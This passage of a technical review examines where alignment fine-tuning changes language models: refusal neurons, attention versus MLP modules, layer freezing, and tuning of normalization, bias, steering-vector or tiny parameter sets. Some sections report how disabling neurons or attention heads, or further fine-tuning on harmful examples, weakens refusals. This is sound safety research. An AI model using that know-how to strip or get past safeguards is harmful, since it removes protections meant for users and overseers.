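Here $d$ is the direction in the residual stream that widens the refusal gap, $w_n$ is what neuron $n$ writes into the stream, and $a_n$ and $\tilde{a}_n$ are its activations on the original and the scrambled request. A neuron scores high only if its activation differs between the two requests and it pushes the output toward or away from refusal.

In Qwen3-4B, the top 50 of 350,208 neurons were all in roughly the last fifth of the network. Disabling them cut the refusal gap by 64 percent, while disabling 50 random neurons in the same layers changed it by 0.2 percent. Copying their activations from harmful prompts into harmless ones accounted for 89.5 percent of the gap and made the model refuse all six harmless prompts tested.

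These neurons mostly control how a refusal begins. Disabling the 50 neurons changed the format of the reply on 80 percent of 520 harmful requests, usually from a stock refusal to a warning that the act is illegal and unethical. The researchers classified only three replies as compliance, and all three contained disclaimers. In a separate test, they counted 12 of 14 refusals as switching to compliance, which is hard to reconcile with three in 520 unless they counted warnings as compliance in that test.

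The evidence is about computation in the tuned model. Liu and colleagues scored only MLP neurons, so they couldn't have found attention heads, and they think tuning hardly changed the neurons they did find. The base model already leaned toward refusal, with a gap of about 4, and tuning raised that gap to about 16. They propose that altered attention weights send a stronger signal through neurons already formed in pretraining. Many MLP changes too small for their weight comparison to detect could have the same effect.

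In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee and colleagues used DPO to make GPT-2 medium less toxic. They found that the MLP weights that promote toxic words were almost unchanged, but the tuned model had learned to avoid activating them.

How much refusals depend on late MLPs varies between models. In a comparison across model families, disabling 50 neurons reduced the refusal gap by 61 percent in Qwen3-4B, by 39 percent in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, and not at all in Gemma-2-9B. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2025) found that disabling a single attention head in Llama 2 raised the success rate of attacks from 4 to 64 percent. Liu and colleagues treat this result as complementary to their own.

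The answer also depends on the behavior. Liu and colleagues tested eight behaviors in Qwen3-4B and found that disabling the top neurons affected only two, refusing harmful requests and resisting false claims. The other six included choosing a language, recalling facts and writing code. For false claims, disabling the neurons reduced the corresponding gap by 80 percent. Gupta and colleagues traced a closely related behavior to attention heads in other models. Both findings can be correct, since a behavior that depends on a head and then a neuron will fail if either is disabled.

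For evidence about trained MLP weights, the grafts in *The Convergence Gap* are more direct, though they included no attention modules for comparison.

### Training only one kind of module

A researcher can also freeze one kind of module and see how well the other learns the task alone. In *Understanding Layer Significance in LLM Alignment* (2024), Shi and colleagues ran a small pilot of this kind and scored the results on MMLU:

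| Modules trained | MMLU score |
|---|---|
| Attention only | 42.03 |
| MLPs only | 43.06 |
| Both | 43.18 |

Training the MLPs alone did about as well on MMLU as training everything, and training attention alone scored about one point lower. Each score has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the gap could be real, but the pilot is weak evidence for it. MMLU is also a poor test of alignment because it mainly measures knowledge.

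One objection to comparing attention-only and MLP-only training at the same LoRA rank is that the MLP-only run trains more parameters, because MLP matrices are larger. In Llama-3.1-8B, it trains about 2.1 times as many. *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) gave the attention-only run a higher rank to make the parameter counts similar, and that run still learned less than the MLP-only one. Adding attention to a run that already trained the MLPs brought little further benefit.

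This is good evidence that MLPs are the better place to put a limited number of trainable parameters, but weaker evidence about where ordinary fine-tuning makes its changes. Freezing attention forces the changes into the MLPs, even if unrestricted training would have changed attention. Both kinds of module can probably learn much of the same behavior, because each adds its output to the same residual stream.

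### Does "attention routes, MLPs write" reconcile the results?

Wu and colleagues had already suggested that attention and MLPs divide the work in *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following* (2024), which compared LLaMA models with their instruction-tuned versions. They reported that tuning made attention heads pick up more relationships involving instruction verbs and shifted the knowledge in the MLPs toward the tasks users ask for. Later studies intervened on the models instead of only describing them, and much of what they found fits the idea that attention routes information and MLPs write the result. Sun and colleagues found that attention heads in the middle layers collect an instruction signal, which neurons in late layers turn into words. Liu and colleagues found late-layer neurons that write refusals in response to signals from earlier parts of the network.

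In any transformer, tuned or not, only attention can move information from the user's instruction to the position where the reply begins, so any behavior that depends on an instruction requires attention heads. Finding that the heads are necessary is therefore little evidence about the effects of alignment fine-tuning.

The slogan is also not a reliable guide to which weights changed. Sun et al. and Liu et al. both describe heads that route and neurons that write, but Sun et al. place the important weight changes in the MLPs, while Liu et al. place them in attention.

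In *PRISM*, reinforcement learning changed attention's value and output matrices most often and its query and key matrices least often. The value and output matrices determine what a head writes to the residual stream, while the query and key matrices determine which positions it attends to. If alignment mainly taught heads to route information differently, one might have expected the opposite, although a head can route differently without any change to its own weights.

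The early neurons that Sun and colleagues found are a problem for the other half of the slogan. When the researchers ranked neurons using only one of their three weight matrices, either the gate or the up matrix alone recovered much of the full ranking, while the down matrix did much worse. Restoring neurons chosen by the gate and up weights together worked best. These weights determine which inputs activate a neuron, so the important change in these MLPs seems to be mostly in what they detect. If an early neuron learns to fire on "reply in capital letters", later attention heads can route this new signal and behave differently even if their own weights haven't changed.

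## Training only some layers and freezing the rest

Weight comparisons and transplants both start from an already trained model. Researchers can also choose before training which layers it can change. They freeze most of the base model, train the remaining layers on the usual data, and test the result.

Freezing layers during training tests something different from a transplant, which adds or removes changes after all the layers have learned together. When a layer is frozen from the start, the other layers can learn to compensate for it. If a model does just as well with the last quarter of its layers frozen, then learning the behavior doesn't require changes there, but ordinary training may still put much of the behavior in those layers.

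### Controls for a freezing experiment

Comparing different sets of layers requires the same number of trainable parameters in each, as does comparing attention with MLPs. All the layers of a Llama model are the same size, so any two layers already match. To compare a fifth of the layers with all of them, a researcher using LoRA can raise the rank in the smaller set, since rank 40 in a fifth of the layers trains as many parameters as rank 8 in every layer.

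The learning rate also needs separate tuning for each condition. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with DPO in two ways, either in every layer or only in one extra layer that they inserted before the first. They scored the results on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares replies with those of a reference model. The length-controlled win rate, in percent, corrects for judges' preference for longer answers:

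| Learning rate | All layers trained | One added layer trained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000005 | 25.20 | 17.53 |
| 0.000005 | 12.05 | 20.66 |

Training every layer looks much better at the lower rate, but training one layer looks much better at the higher rate. Researchers who tried only one of these rates could confidently draw the wrong conclusion about location.

The remaining control is to train a randomly chosen set of layers of the same size, preferably several such sets. Fine-tuning often still works when part of the network is frozen, so a good score from carefully selected layers is weak evidence for the selection method unless random sets score worse.

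### Ranking matrices with a learned mask

Shi, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Layer Significance in LLM Alignment*, whose pilot compared attention with MLPs, developed a way to choose what to freeze. Their "layers" are single weight matrices. Llama 2-7B and Mistral-7B-v0.1 each have 225 of them, seven in each of 32 transformer layers plus the output head. The method has five steps:

1. Fine-tune the base model, usually with LoRA, until the loss is stable. This gives a change $\Delta\theta_i$ for each matrix $i$.
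2. Freeze both the base weights and the changes, and give each matrix a score $s_i$ that scales its change:
$$\theta_i = \theta_i^{\mathrm{base}} + \sigma(s_i)\,\Delta\theta_i$$
3. Use gradient descent on the scores alone to minimize the loss on the alignment data. The logistic function $\sigma$ keeps each scaling factor between 0 and 1.
4. Rank the matrices by score and treat the top 75 percent as important.
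5. Return to the base model and fine-tune again with the other 25 percent frozen.

The third step took only 11 minutes. Its gradient shows what the score measures:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_i} = \sigma(s_i)\,\big(1-\sigma(s_i)\big)\,\big\langle \nabla_{\theta_i}\mathcal{L},\, \Delta\theta_i \big\rangle$$

A matrix's score rises when moving its weights further in the direction they changed would lower the loss $\mathcal{L}$. A large change alone doesn't guarantee a high score, so the score is a better guide to function than a weight norm. But each score depends on all the other changes being in place. If two matrices learned the same thing, removing a little of either change would barely raise the loss, and both could rank low.

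### Is a 90 percent overlap a lot?

Shi and colleagues' best-known result is that the important matrices overlap by nearly 90 percent across three instruction datasets, which range in size from LIMA's 1,000 examples to 52,000 machine-generated ones. They measure overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of matrices in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

This measure has a high floor here because each set contains three quarters of the matrices. Two random sets would have 56.25 percent of all matrices in common and would cover 93.75 percent between them, so their expected similarity is 0.60. Even the least similar pair possible would score about 0.5. Against that baseline, Shi and colleagues report:

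| Rankings compared | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|
| Random sets (expected) | 0.60 |
| Different datasets, same model | 0.89–0.93 |
| Different random seeds, same dataset | 0.91–0.92 |
| LoRA and full fine-tuning, same dataset | 0.80–0.86 |
| 1 percent of training and any later stage | 0.69–0.70 |
| Llama 2-7B and Mistral-7B | 0.66–0.75 |

The datasets agree more than chance would predict, which is easier to see in the lowest-ranked matrices. At a similarity of 0.90, two datasets share about 47 of the 56 matrices each selects for freezing, compared with 14 expected by chance. Changing the dataset alters the ranking barely more than changing the random seed does.

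The researchers conclude that alignment gives a model similar capabilities whatever the data, and they connect this to the finding that alignment mostly shifts stylistic tokens. The overlap is weaker evidence for this conclusion than they suggest, because switching from LoRA to full fine-tuning changed the ranking more than switching datasets did. The ranking therefore partly reflects the training method. It may also reflect the base model, since some matrices could be easier to use for almost any new task. A ranking from a fine-tune on ordinary text, the kind of comparison Altaf recommends for weight changes, would help separate these explanations.

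### What the ranking is good for

Shi and colleagues froze the lowest-ranked quarter of layers in three models, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. This improved 23 of 24 scores across four benchmarks. The gains were small, between 0.11 and 0.31 points out of ten on MT-Bench. The runs with frozen layers used the learning rates that worked best without freezing, which if anything put the frozen runs at a disadvantage.

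The researchers also compared their choice with simpler ones on Llama 2-7B. GPT-4o scored the conversations, Vicuna being a set of single-turn questions:

| Matrices frozen (about a quarter) | MMLU | Vicuna | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.58 | 5.78 | 3.98 |
| Random, first draw | 44.23 | 5.72 | 3.96 |
| Random, second draw | 43.98 | 5.62 | 3.89 |
| Closest to the input | 44.02 | 5.58 | 3.71 |
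| Closest to the output | 44.61 | 5.65 | 3.99 |
| Lowest-ranked | 45.78 | 5.90 | 4.15 |

The ranking did better than both random draws on these three tests, though one draw was slightly ahead on a fourth test, of common sense. Freezing a random quarter reduced performance very little, so the ranking mostly explains the small improvement, not why freezing works.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain. In the main comparison, what appears to be the same frozen run scores 4.33 on MT-Bench instead of 4.15, and the unfrozen one scores 4.02 instead of 3.98. The gain is 0.31 or 0.17, depending on which pair is used, and the discrepancy is as large as several of the gains in other models.

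Freezing the matrices closest to the input hurt conversational performance most, while freezing those closest to the output barely changed the MT-Bench score. This is evidence against the idea that alignment has to happen in the last layers.

The researchers then tried training only the highest-ranked matrices of Mistral-7B-v0.1:

| Matrices trained | MMLU | Vicuna | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61.95 | 6.25 | 4.68 |
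| Top 30 percent | 61.89 | 6.27 | 4.75 |
| Top 20 percent | 61.83 | 6.12 | 4.53 |
| Top 10 percent | 62.09 | 5.99 | 4.39 |
| Top 30 percent in Llama 2-7B's ranking | 61.77 | 6.11 | 4.60 |

Training 30 percent of the matrices worked as well as training all of them, while training only 10 percent lowered scores by about 0.3 points on each conversation test. MMLU scores hardly changed in any condition. The researchers expected this because they see MMLU as a check that the model retains what it learned in pretraining.

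The last row is a partial control because it uses a ranking from a different model. Using that ranking instead of Mistral's own lowered scores by only 0.16 points on Vicuna and 0.15 on MT-Bench, although the two rankings overlap only a little more than expected by chance. Many different sets of matrices may therefore be able to learn this behavior. Training a random 30 percent of the matrices would test that directly.

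These percentages are also of matrices, not weights. In Mistral-7B, an MLP matrix has 14 times as many weights as a key matrix, so 30 percent of the matrices can contain much more or less than 30 percent of the model's weights.

### Training one segment at a time

Zhao, Gong and colleagues, who found the sharpest drop in similarity between base and tuned models near the output, ran a more direct test of depth. They divided OLMo 2 models into five equal segments, attached LoRA matrices to some segments only, and kept the number of trainable parameters nearly constant. These are the GSM8K accuracies:

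| Model | All five segments | Best choice | Segments in the best choice, from the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.28 | 0.375 | Second |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.27 | 0.30 | Second, third and fourth |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.29 | 0.32 | Second and third |

The study calls the winning segment in the 7B model "upper-middle", but its notation places that segment in what is usually called the lower middle. It labels the bottom segment 10000 and the winning one 01000, so the winning segment lies between 20 and 40 percent of the way from input to output.

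Training only the first or last of the five segments did worse than training all of them. Training only the first segment gave a score of 0.22 in the 13B model and 0.25 in the 32B model. Training only the last gave 0.135 in the 1B model, compared with 0.19 for all five. So training only the layers whose representations changed most worked poorly.

The best setting differs for each model size, and the researchers chose it using the benchmark scores, which tends to exaggerate its advantage. If they used all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, the 7B model's gain is far too large to be sampling error, but the larger models' 3-point gains are borderline.

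The full-training scores are a bigger concern because they are almost identical from 7 to 32 billion parameters, although larger models usually do much better on grade-school math. Vergara-Browne and colleagues got a newer 32-billion-parameter Olmo model to 72.2 percent with a 545-byte program. Scores near 0.3 may therefore reflect the training setup or answer format as much as mathematical ability, and a segment could score highest only because training it did less damage.

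Dividing the 13B model more finely, into ten segments, gave a similar curve on ToxiGen, a dataset about recognizing hate speech. Accuracy rose from 0.450 for the first segment to 0.477 for the fifth, then fell to 0.382 for the last. But if the researchers scored ToxiGen as a yes-or-no question, as is common, all ten accuracies are below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

### DPO in the first layer and in the last

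Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, found an even larger difference between the two ends of the network. They gave Llama-3.1-8B ordinary SFT, then ran DPO on one or three layers at the bottom or top while freezing the others. Each layer has the same number of weights, so the parameter counts match. Arena-Hard is another benchmark in which a model judges replies, and the MT-Bench scores are averages over both turns:

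| Layers trained with DPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the SFT model) | 3.06 | 3.60 | 6.71 |
| Last | 4.03 | 8.20 | 5.67 |
| Last three | 4.05 | 10.40 | 6.32 |
| First | 14.94 | 24.80 | 7.37 |
| First three | 16.38 | 25.30 | 7.40 |
| All | 20.16 | 26.20 | 7.47 |

Training the first layer alone produced about 70 percent of full DPO's gain on AlpacaEval 2 and 94 percent of its gain on Arena-Hard. Training the last layer alone produced 6 percent of the gain on AlpacaEval 2 and 20 percent on Arena-Hard. The pattern was the same for Llama-3.2-3B, which scored 9.49 on AlpacaEval 2 when only the first layer was trained, 3.52 when only the last was trained, and 11.44 with full DPO.

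The first layer's success is convincing because a badly chosen learning rate would be unlikely to produce it, but the last layer's failure is less convincing. All the single-layer and three-layer runs used a learning rate of 0.000005, ten times the rate the researchers selected for full DPO on this model. Training the last layer lowered the MT-Bench score to a full point below its starting value, which suggests the training was damaging the model, and a lower rate might have given a better result. The experiment leaves out the middle layers, so it doesn't conflict with the advantage Zhao, Gong and colleagues found there.

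Zhu, Zhang and Wang then froze every layer of the SFT model and inserted a new one before the first. The new layer was a copy of the first with its two output matrices set to zero, so it initially passed the residual stream through unchanged. Training only this layer with DPO gave a score of 20.45 on AlpacaEval 2, slightly above full DPO.

### Why an early edit can do so much

A small change in an early layer can have a large effect because every later layer takes its input from the residual stream. Retraining only the first of 32 layers can change what the other 31 compute, whereas if a researcher retrains only the last layer, that layer has to produce the whole change.

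An early layer can also affect the reply through its processing of the prompt. If it marks some words as a request, attention in later layers can carry that information to the position where the reply begins. The last layer can't affect the reply this way, because its output at each position affects only the next-token prediction at that position.

A retrained early layer can therefore use abilities that the later layers already have. Gupta and colleagues saw something similar when they added one direction at layer 12 of an unchanged base model. The model began to follow misleading cues, as its SFT version does.

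Even if training an early layer alone could produce the behavior, late layers can still change most in ordinary fine-tuning. When every layer is trainable, gradient descent can lower the loss by changing the late ones.

This might also explain why the second fifth of the layers did better than the first in OLMo 2. Middle layers receive vectors that already combine information from several words, and they still have many layers above them. But the first layer was enough for much of the DPO gain in Llama, so the best depth probably depends on the task and the training method.

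### Freezing layers to preserve refusals

Other experiments start with a tuned model and test which layers to protect. Further fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, even when the new data is harmless. If refusals depend on a particular group of layers, freezing those layers should preserve the refusals.

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) identified a contiguous block of middle layers that distinguishes malicious questions from normal ones. According to Baek's slides on the paper, the researchers first compared activations for pairs of normal questions with activations for pairs of one normal and one malicious question. In the chat models, a gap between the two kinds of pair appeared in the middle layers. The researchers then scaled the weights of different ranges of layers and counted how often the model refused harmless questions that sound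 dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

This method identified the safety layers as layers 6–12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6–14 in Llama-2-7b-chat, 6–11 in Gemma-2b-it and 11–15 in Phi-3-mini. Freezing these layers during later fine-tuning led to far fewer harmful replies than full fine-tuning, with similar performance on the new task.

Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, report that freezing 7.5 percent of a model's computing units, mainly individual neurons and input channels, preserved its safety during fine-tuning. But they also found that aligned models differed from unaligned ones throughout the network, including the earliest layers. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) cites an earlier analysis in which freezing safety-critical neurons did not generally prevent later fine-tuning from removing the model's safety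 protections.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, studied six tuned models from four families. They compared freezing the layers where they had located refusal with a control, freezing the same number of layers elsewhere in the network. When the new data contained only a few harmful examples, freezing the located layers preserved refusals better on average than freezing the control layers in all four models they compared. With more harmful examples, refusals fell almost to zero in all six models despite the freezing.

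Lee and colleagues also tested the published safety layers on the four models in which Li, Yao and colleagues had located them. Freezing those layers preserved refusals no better than freezing the same number of other layers. Lee and colleagues point to a difference in the data, saying that the original tests used ordinary instructions or hidden triggers. However, Baek lists harmful data among the data used in those tests as well.

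The choice of layers had some effect. After the freezing, a separate safety model rated the replies from all six models as less harmful, and the control produced almost none of this improvement. Many replies gave a legal or ethical warning without refusing.

To locate the change, Lee and colleagues copied activations from the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into the damaged model, one layer at a time. After unrestricted training, copying layer 15 restored refusals. When they froze layers 0 to 17 and repeated the training, refusals returned only when they copied layer 27 or 28. The new location had to be above layer 17, because the two models are identical up to that layer and copying activations there does nothing. But it was about ten layers above the frozen block, so where later training disrupts refusal depends partly on which layers it can change.

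The ability to recognize a harmful request may not belong to the safety layers either. Lee and colleagues trained linear classifiers on model activations to separate harmful from harmless prompts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.95 to 0.98 on aligned models and 0.91 to 0.94 on the base models they came from. Most of the information needed to separate the prompts was therefore present in the activations before alignment fine-tuning.

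## Training only normalization, bias, embedding or output parameters

Some researchers freeze every large matrix in the network and train only the normalization weights, or one added vector per layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 266,240 normalization weights, about 0.003 percent of its parameters. If training so few parameters could produce a good assistant, the large matrices would not have to change.

### What each kind of parameter can change

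In a Llama model, each normalization step multiplies the rescaled vector $\hat{x}$ by 4,096 learned gains $g_j$, one per entry, or channel. The next matrix $W$ receives the result:

$$W(g \odot \hat{x}) = \big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\big)\,\hat{x}$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\mathrm{diag}(g)$ is a matrix with the gains on its diagonal. The equation shows that one can fold the gains into $W$, so raising gain $j$ by 5 percent has the same effect as multiplying column $j$ of $W$ by 1.05. Training the gains can therefore make a module more or less sensitive to a channel, but it can't change one neuron's effective weight on that channel without scaling every other neuron's weight on it by the same factor.

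Training only the normalization gains can change the model's computation a lot, even though there are just 266,240 of them. In each layer, one set of gains scales the inputs to the query, key and value matrices, and another scales the inputs to the MLP's gate and up matrices. A final set scales the inputs to the output head. This is equivalent to rescaling the columns of these matrices, which hold about 5.1 billion weights, or 63 percent of the model.

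A bias turns $Wx$ into $Wx + b$, which adds the same vector whatever the input. Llama-3.1-8B has no biases, so researchers add a trainable vector to the residual stream after each layer instead:

$$h_\ell \;\rightarrow\; h_\ell + s_\ell$$

Adding a constant vector to the output of a layer's down matrix is equivalent to giving that matrix a bias. For 32 layers, this requires 131,072 parameters, about 0.0016 percent of the model. The vector's effect varies with the input because later layers combine it with whatever else the residual stream contains.

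The embedding and the output head are much larger, at 525 million weights each. Changing a token's row in the embedding changes the network's input wherever that token appears, which can affect the output of every layer. Changing the output head affects only the mapping from the final vector to token scores, so all the vectors inside the network stay the same for a given text. They differ only after the model generates a different token and that token becomes part of the input.

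### Biases and normalization in BERT

This line of work began with BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words and that researchers mostly fine-tuned for classification. *BitFit* (2021) trained only BERT's biases. With small or medium datasets, this did about as well as training the whole model. With larger datasets, it was competitive only with other methods that train a small share of the weights.

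ValizadehAslani and Liang (2024), in *LayerNorm*, compared bias training with normalization training on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. They added a useful control, training the same number of weights chosen at random. The averages below are plain means of nine test scores:

| Trained in BERT-large | Weights | Average | Sentiment (SST-2) | Entailment (RTE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 333,581,314 | 80.9 | 91.8 | 70.6 |
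| Biases | 274,434 | 79.9 | 92.8 | 68.7 |
| Normalization | 51,202 | 79.2 | 92.6 | 68.2 |
| Random weights | 51,202 | 75.7 | 92.4 | 56.2 |

Training the random weights matched full fine-tuning on sentiment but did little better than guessing on entailment, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Normalization weights clearly worked better than random ones, but almost any small set would have achieved much of the average score.

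The 51,202 trained weights seem to include a new classifier as well as normalization parameters. One gain vector and one bias vector in each of BERT-large's 24 layers account for 49,152 weights, and the remaining 2,050 are exactly the number needed for a two-way classifier on top of the model.

Qi, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter-Efficient Tuning on Layer Normalization for Pre-trained Language Models*, tested normalization training on GPT-2 medium, which generates text as current assistants do. On dialogue summarization, training only the normalization parameters scored 42.8 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, compared with 39.3 for training only the biases and 44.7 for full fine-tuning. Dialogue summarization is still a narrow task with a fixed kind of output.

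### Normalization and image captions

In *Tuning LayerNorm in Attention*, Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2023) attached an image encoder to larger language models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, and fine-tuned them to describe and answer questions about pictures.

Despite the title, their main setting trains more than normalization. It also trains the word embeddings, the output head and the connector, which maps image features into the language model. These make up 3.78 percent of the parameters at the 7-billion scale. A separate variant trains normalization alone, or 0.004 percent. The table gives scores for captions on the MSCOCO dataset, measured by agreement with captions that people wrote:

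| Language model | Full fine-tuning | Main setting | Normalization only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 67.5 | 80.9 | 79.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 65.1 | 88.9 | 65.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 66.3 | 75.3 | 60.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 73.9 | 82.9 | 68.3 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 64.2 | 75.0 | 52.7 |

The main setting beat full fine-tuning in all five models. Training normalization alone beat full fine-tuning in one model, tied in one and lost in three, so most of the main setting's advantage on this test seems to depend on the other trained parts. The comparison varies with the test, since Zhao, Tu and colleagues report that normalization alone beat full fine-tuning by 10 percent across three captioning and question-answering tasks. The connector had already learned from three passes over a large caption dataset, so fine-tuning did not have to teach the model to use images from scratch.

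### One added vector per layer

More recent work uses reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, froze all the original weights and trained one added vector per layer, often called a steering vector. The model received a reward when its reply contained the correct answer inside a box command. These are the GSM8K scores after training on GSM8K:

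| Model | Before training | Full fine-tuning | Added vectors | LoRA, rank 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 78.9 | 73.8 | 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 86.5 | 79.9 | 85.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 76.5 | 70.4 | 74.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 85.4 |

The vectors recovered most of the improvement in every model. But base Llama-3.1-8B's score of near 1 percent mainly shows that it rarely puts a correct answer in the required box, so much of the jump to 70 percent may come from a change in format.

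Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies reasoning skills the base model already has. To reach this conclusion, they assume that an added vector can only amplify existing features. The assumption is plausible because the vector carries no information about the particular problem, but the experiment doesn't test it. They also tried only a narrow range of training settings. When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on MATH, a harder dataset, the vectors beat full fine-tuning by 7 points, which may mean that the full fine-tuning run had poor settings.

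### What the added vectors do

In a follow-up, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained a vector at only one layer at a time. This is a well-controlled test of depth because every run trains the same number of parameters. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average over six mathematics benchmarks was:

| What they trained | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing, random sampling | 14.3 |
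| Nothing, always taking the top token | 24.8 |
| Vector at the last layer | 29.4 |
| Vector at the best single layer (16, counting from 0) | 40.1 |
| Vectors at all 28 layers | 42.9 |
| Every weight | 43.8 |

The trained models also used random sampling, so the first row is their baseline. Always taking the top token, without any training, produced more than a third of the gain from full fine-tuning.

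A single vector recovered between about 70 and 87 percent of the full gain at 25 of the 28 layers. The exceptions were layers 23, 24 and the last layer. The researchers attribute the results at layers 23 and 24 to an interaction with a later normalization step. So a vector's success at layer 16 is little evidence that full fine-tuning makes its important changes there.

The vectors also don't all work the same way. The last-layer vector mostly made the model more likely to begin its reply with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the untrained model's score by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the last-layer vector.

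The vector one layer earlier worked mainly through the final layer's MLP. A constant vector can get through attention without changing where the heads look. If it adds a constant $c$ to every value a head averages, then, because the attention weights sum to one,

$$\sum_j a_{ij}(v_j + c) = \sum_j a_{ij}v_j + c$$

The constant comes out unchanged, and the MLP receives it. A vector trained directly at the MLP's input did equally well.

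Vectors trained at earlier layers were harder to interpret. When an early vector's effect reached a later layer, it was nearly orthogonal to the vector trained there, so the two seem to achieve similar scores through different mechanisms.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, vectors at all layers reached 25.8, compared with 26.4 for full fine-tuning and 11.7 before training. The last-layer vector helped much less than in Qwen, and it favored the word "Step".

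The vectors often transferred between a base model and its tuned version. Vectors trained on base Llama-3.1-8B gave the instruct version 74 percent of the improvement it got from its own vectors, but vectors trained on the instruct version gave the base model only 28 percent of the improvement it got from its own.

### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the count further with a method called TinyLoRA. It starts from the singular value decomposition of each matrix and keeps only the two strongest pairs of directions, $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$. The new matrix is

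$$W' = W + U\Sigma\left(\sum_i v_i P_i\right)V^{T}$$

Each $P_i$ is a fixed random 2 × 2 matrix, and training changes only the numbers $v_i$. Many weight matrices can share the same $v_i$, so 13 numbers can adjust all 196 attention and MLP matrices throughout Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

After reinforcement learning on hard mathematics problems, the model scored:

| Trained numbers | GSM8K | MATH500 | Average of six benchmarks |
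|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2 | 64.6 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 53.2 |
| 100,352 | 92.8 | 78.0 | 54.6 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 55.2 |

Training just 13 parameters produced about two thirds of the average gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 produced 87 percent. Nearly two thirds of the 13-parameter gain comes from two competition sets with only 30 and 40 problems, so the exact size of that gain is uncertain. The 10-point rise on MATH500 is more reliable because that set has 500 problems.

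The best-known result, 91 percent on GSM8K with 13 trained parameters, comes from a separate run trained on GSM8K. The same model started at 76 percent in that run instead of 88.2 percent, so the improvement is either 15 points or about 3, depending on which baseline is right.

Reinforcement learning did much better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with so few trained parameters. With 13 parameters, reinforcement learning reached 91 percent and SFT reached 83. With 120, they reached 95 and 84 percent. Morris and colleagues suggest that SFT makes a model fit every token of the example, including details that don't matter, while in reinforcement learning the only signal is whether the answer was right. Developers usually begin turning a base model into an assistant with SFT, so the strongest results for tiny parameter sets may not apply to that stage.

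Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. With fewer than five trained parameters, Llama models barely improved. Morris and colleagues also suggest that the model may only need to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers, an idea close to the superficial alignment hypothesis. They did not test this, and their results cover only mathematics.

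### A possible lower limit

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, concluding that reasoning needs a minimum number of trainable parameters. They applied reinforcement learning on mathematics to a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The average score was 40.5 before training, 41.8 after training only normalization, 42.5 with LoRA and 44.9 with full fine-tuning. Training only scaling vectors for keys, values and MLP activations lowered the score to 22.3.

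Training only the normalization parameters may have improved scores even less than this. The plain mean of the study's six listed benchmarks is 36.6 before training, 36.1 after normalization-only training, and 38.8 after full fine-tuning.

But the experiment is weak evidence for a minimum, because every method used the same learning rate, 0.00001. At that rate, a gain could move by only about 0.01 over 1,024 steps of Adam. ValizadehAslani and Liang had used rates 10 to 100 times higher for normalization, and Morris and colleagues chose the best of seven rates for each number of parameters. A shortage of parameters also can't explain the score of 22.3, since the model would have stayed at 40.5 if the scaling vectors had kept their starting values.

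### Training the output head first

Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, studied the output head, which the paper calls the classifier. Tomihari trained Pythia-2.8B with ordinary SFT on instructions and then with reinforcement learning, in which a separate model scored Pythia's replies to a broad set of prompts. This is closer to assistant training than the mathematics runs are.

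In an ordinary run, the output head reached its final position sooner than the other parts. Tomihari divided each part's movement by that part's own total, so the result shows when the head changed, not how much. This finding led to classifier-first reinforcement learning, which trains only the head at first and then the whole model.

The first stage, which trained only the head, barely raised the reward. It mostly changed the scores of structural tokens, such as the end-of-text marker and "Supplementary". The second stage then improved faster than ordinary reinforcement learning, especially in its first pass over the data. Part of that advantage could come from the extra training, because the comparison counts the head-only stage as epoch 0.

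The output head has far more weights than a set of added vectors, so the small effect of training it can't be due to a lack of parameters. A more likely reason is that training the head only changes how the final hidden state is converted into token scores, while a change in an earlier layer can alter the hidden state itself. The vector added at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had the same disadvantage and also did worse than vectors added at most other layers.

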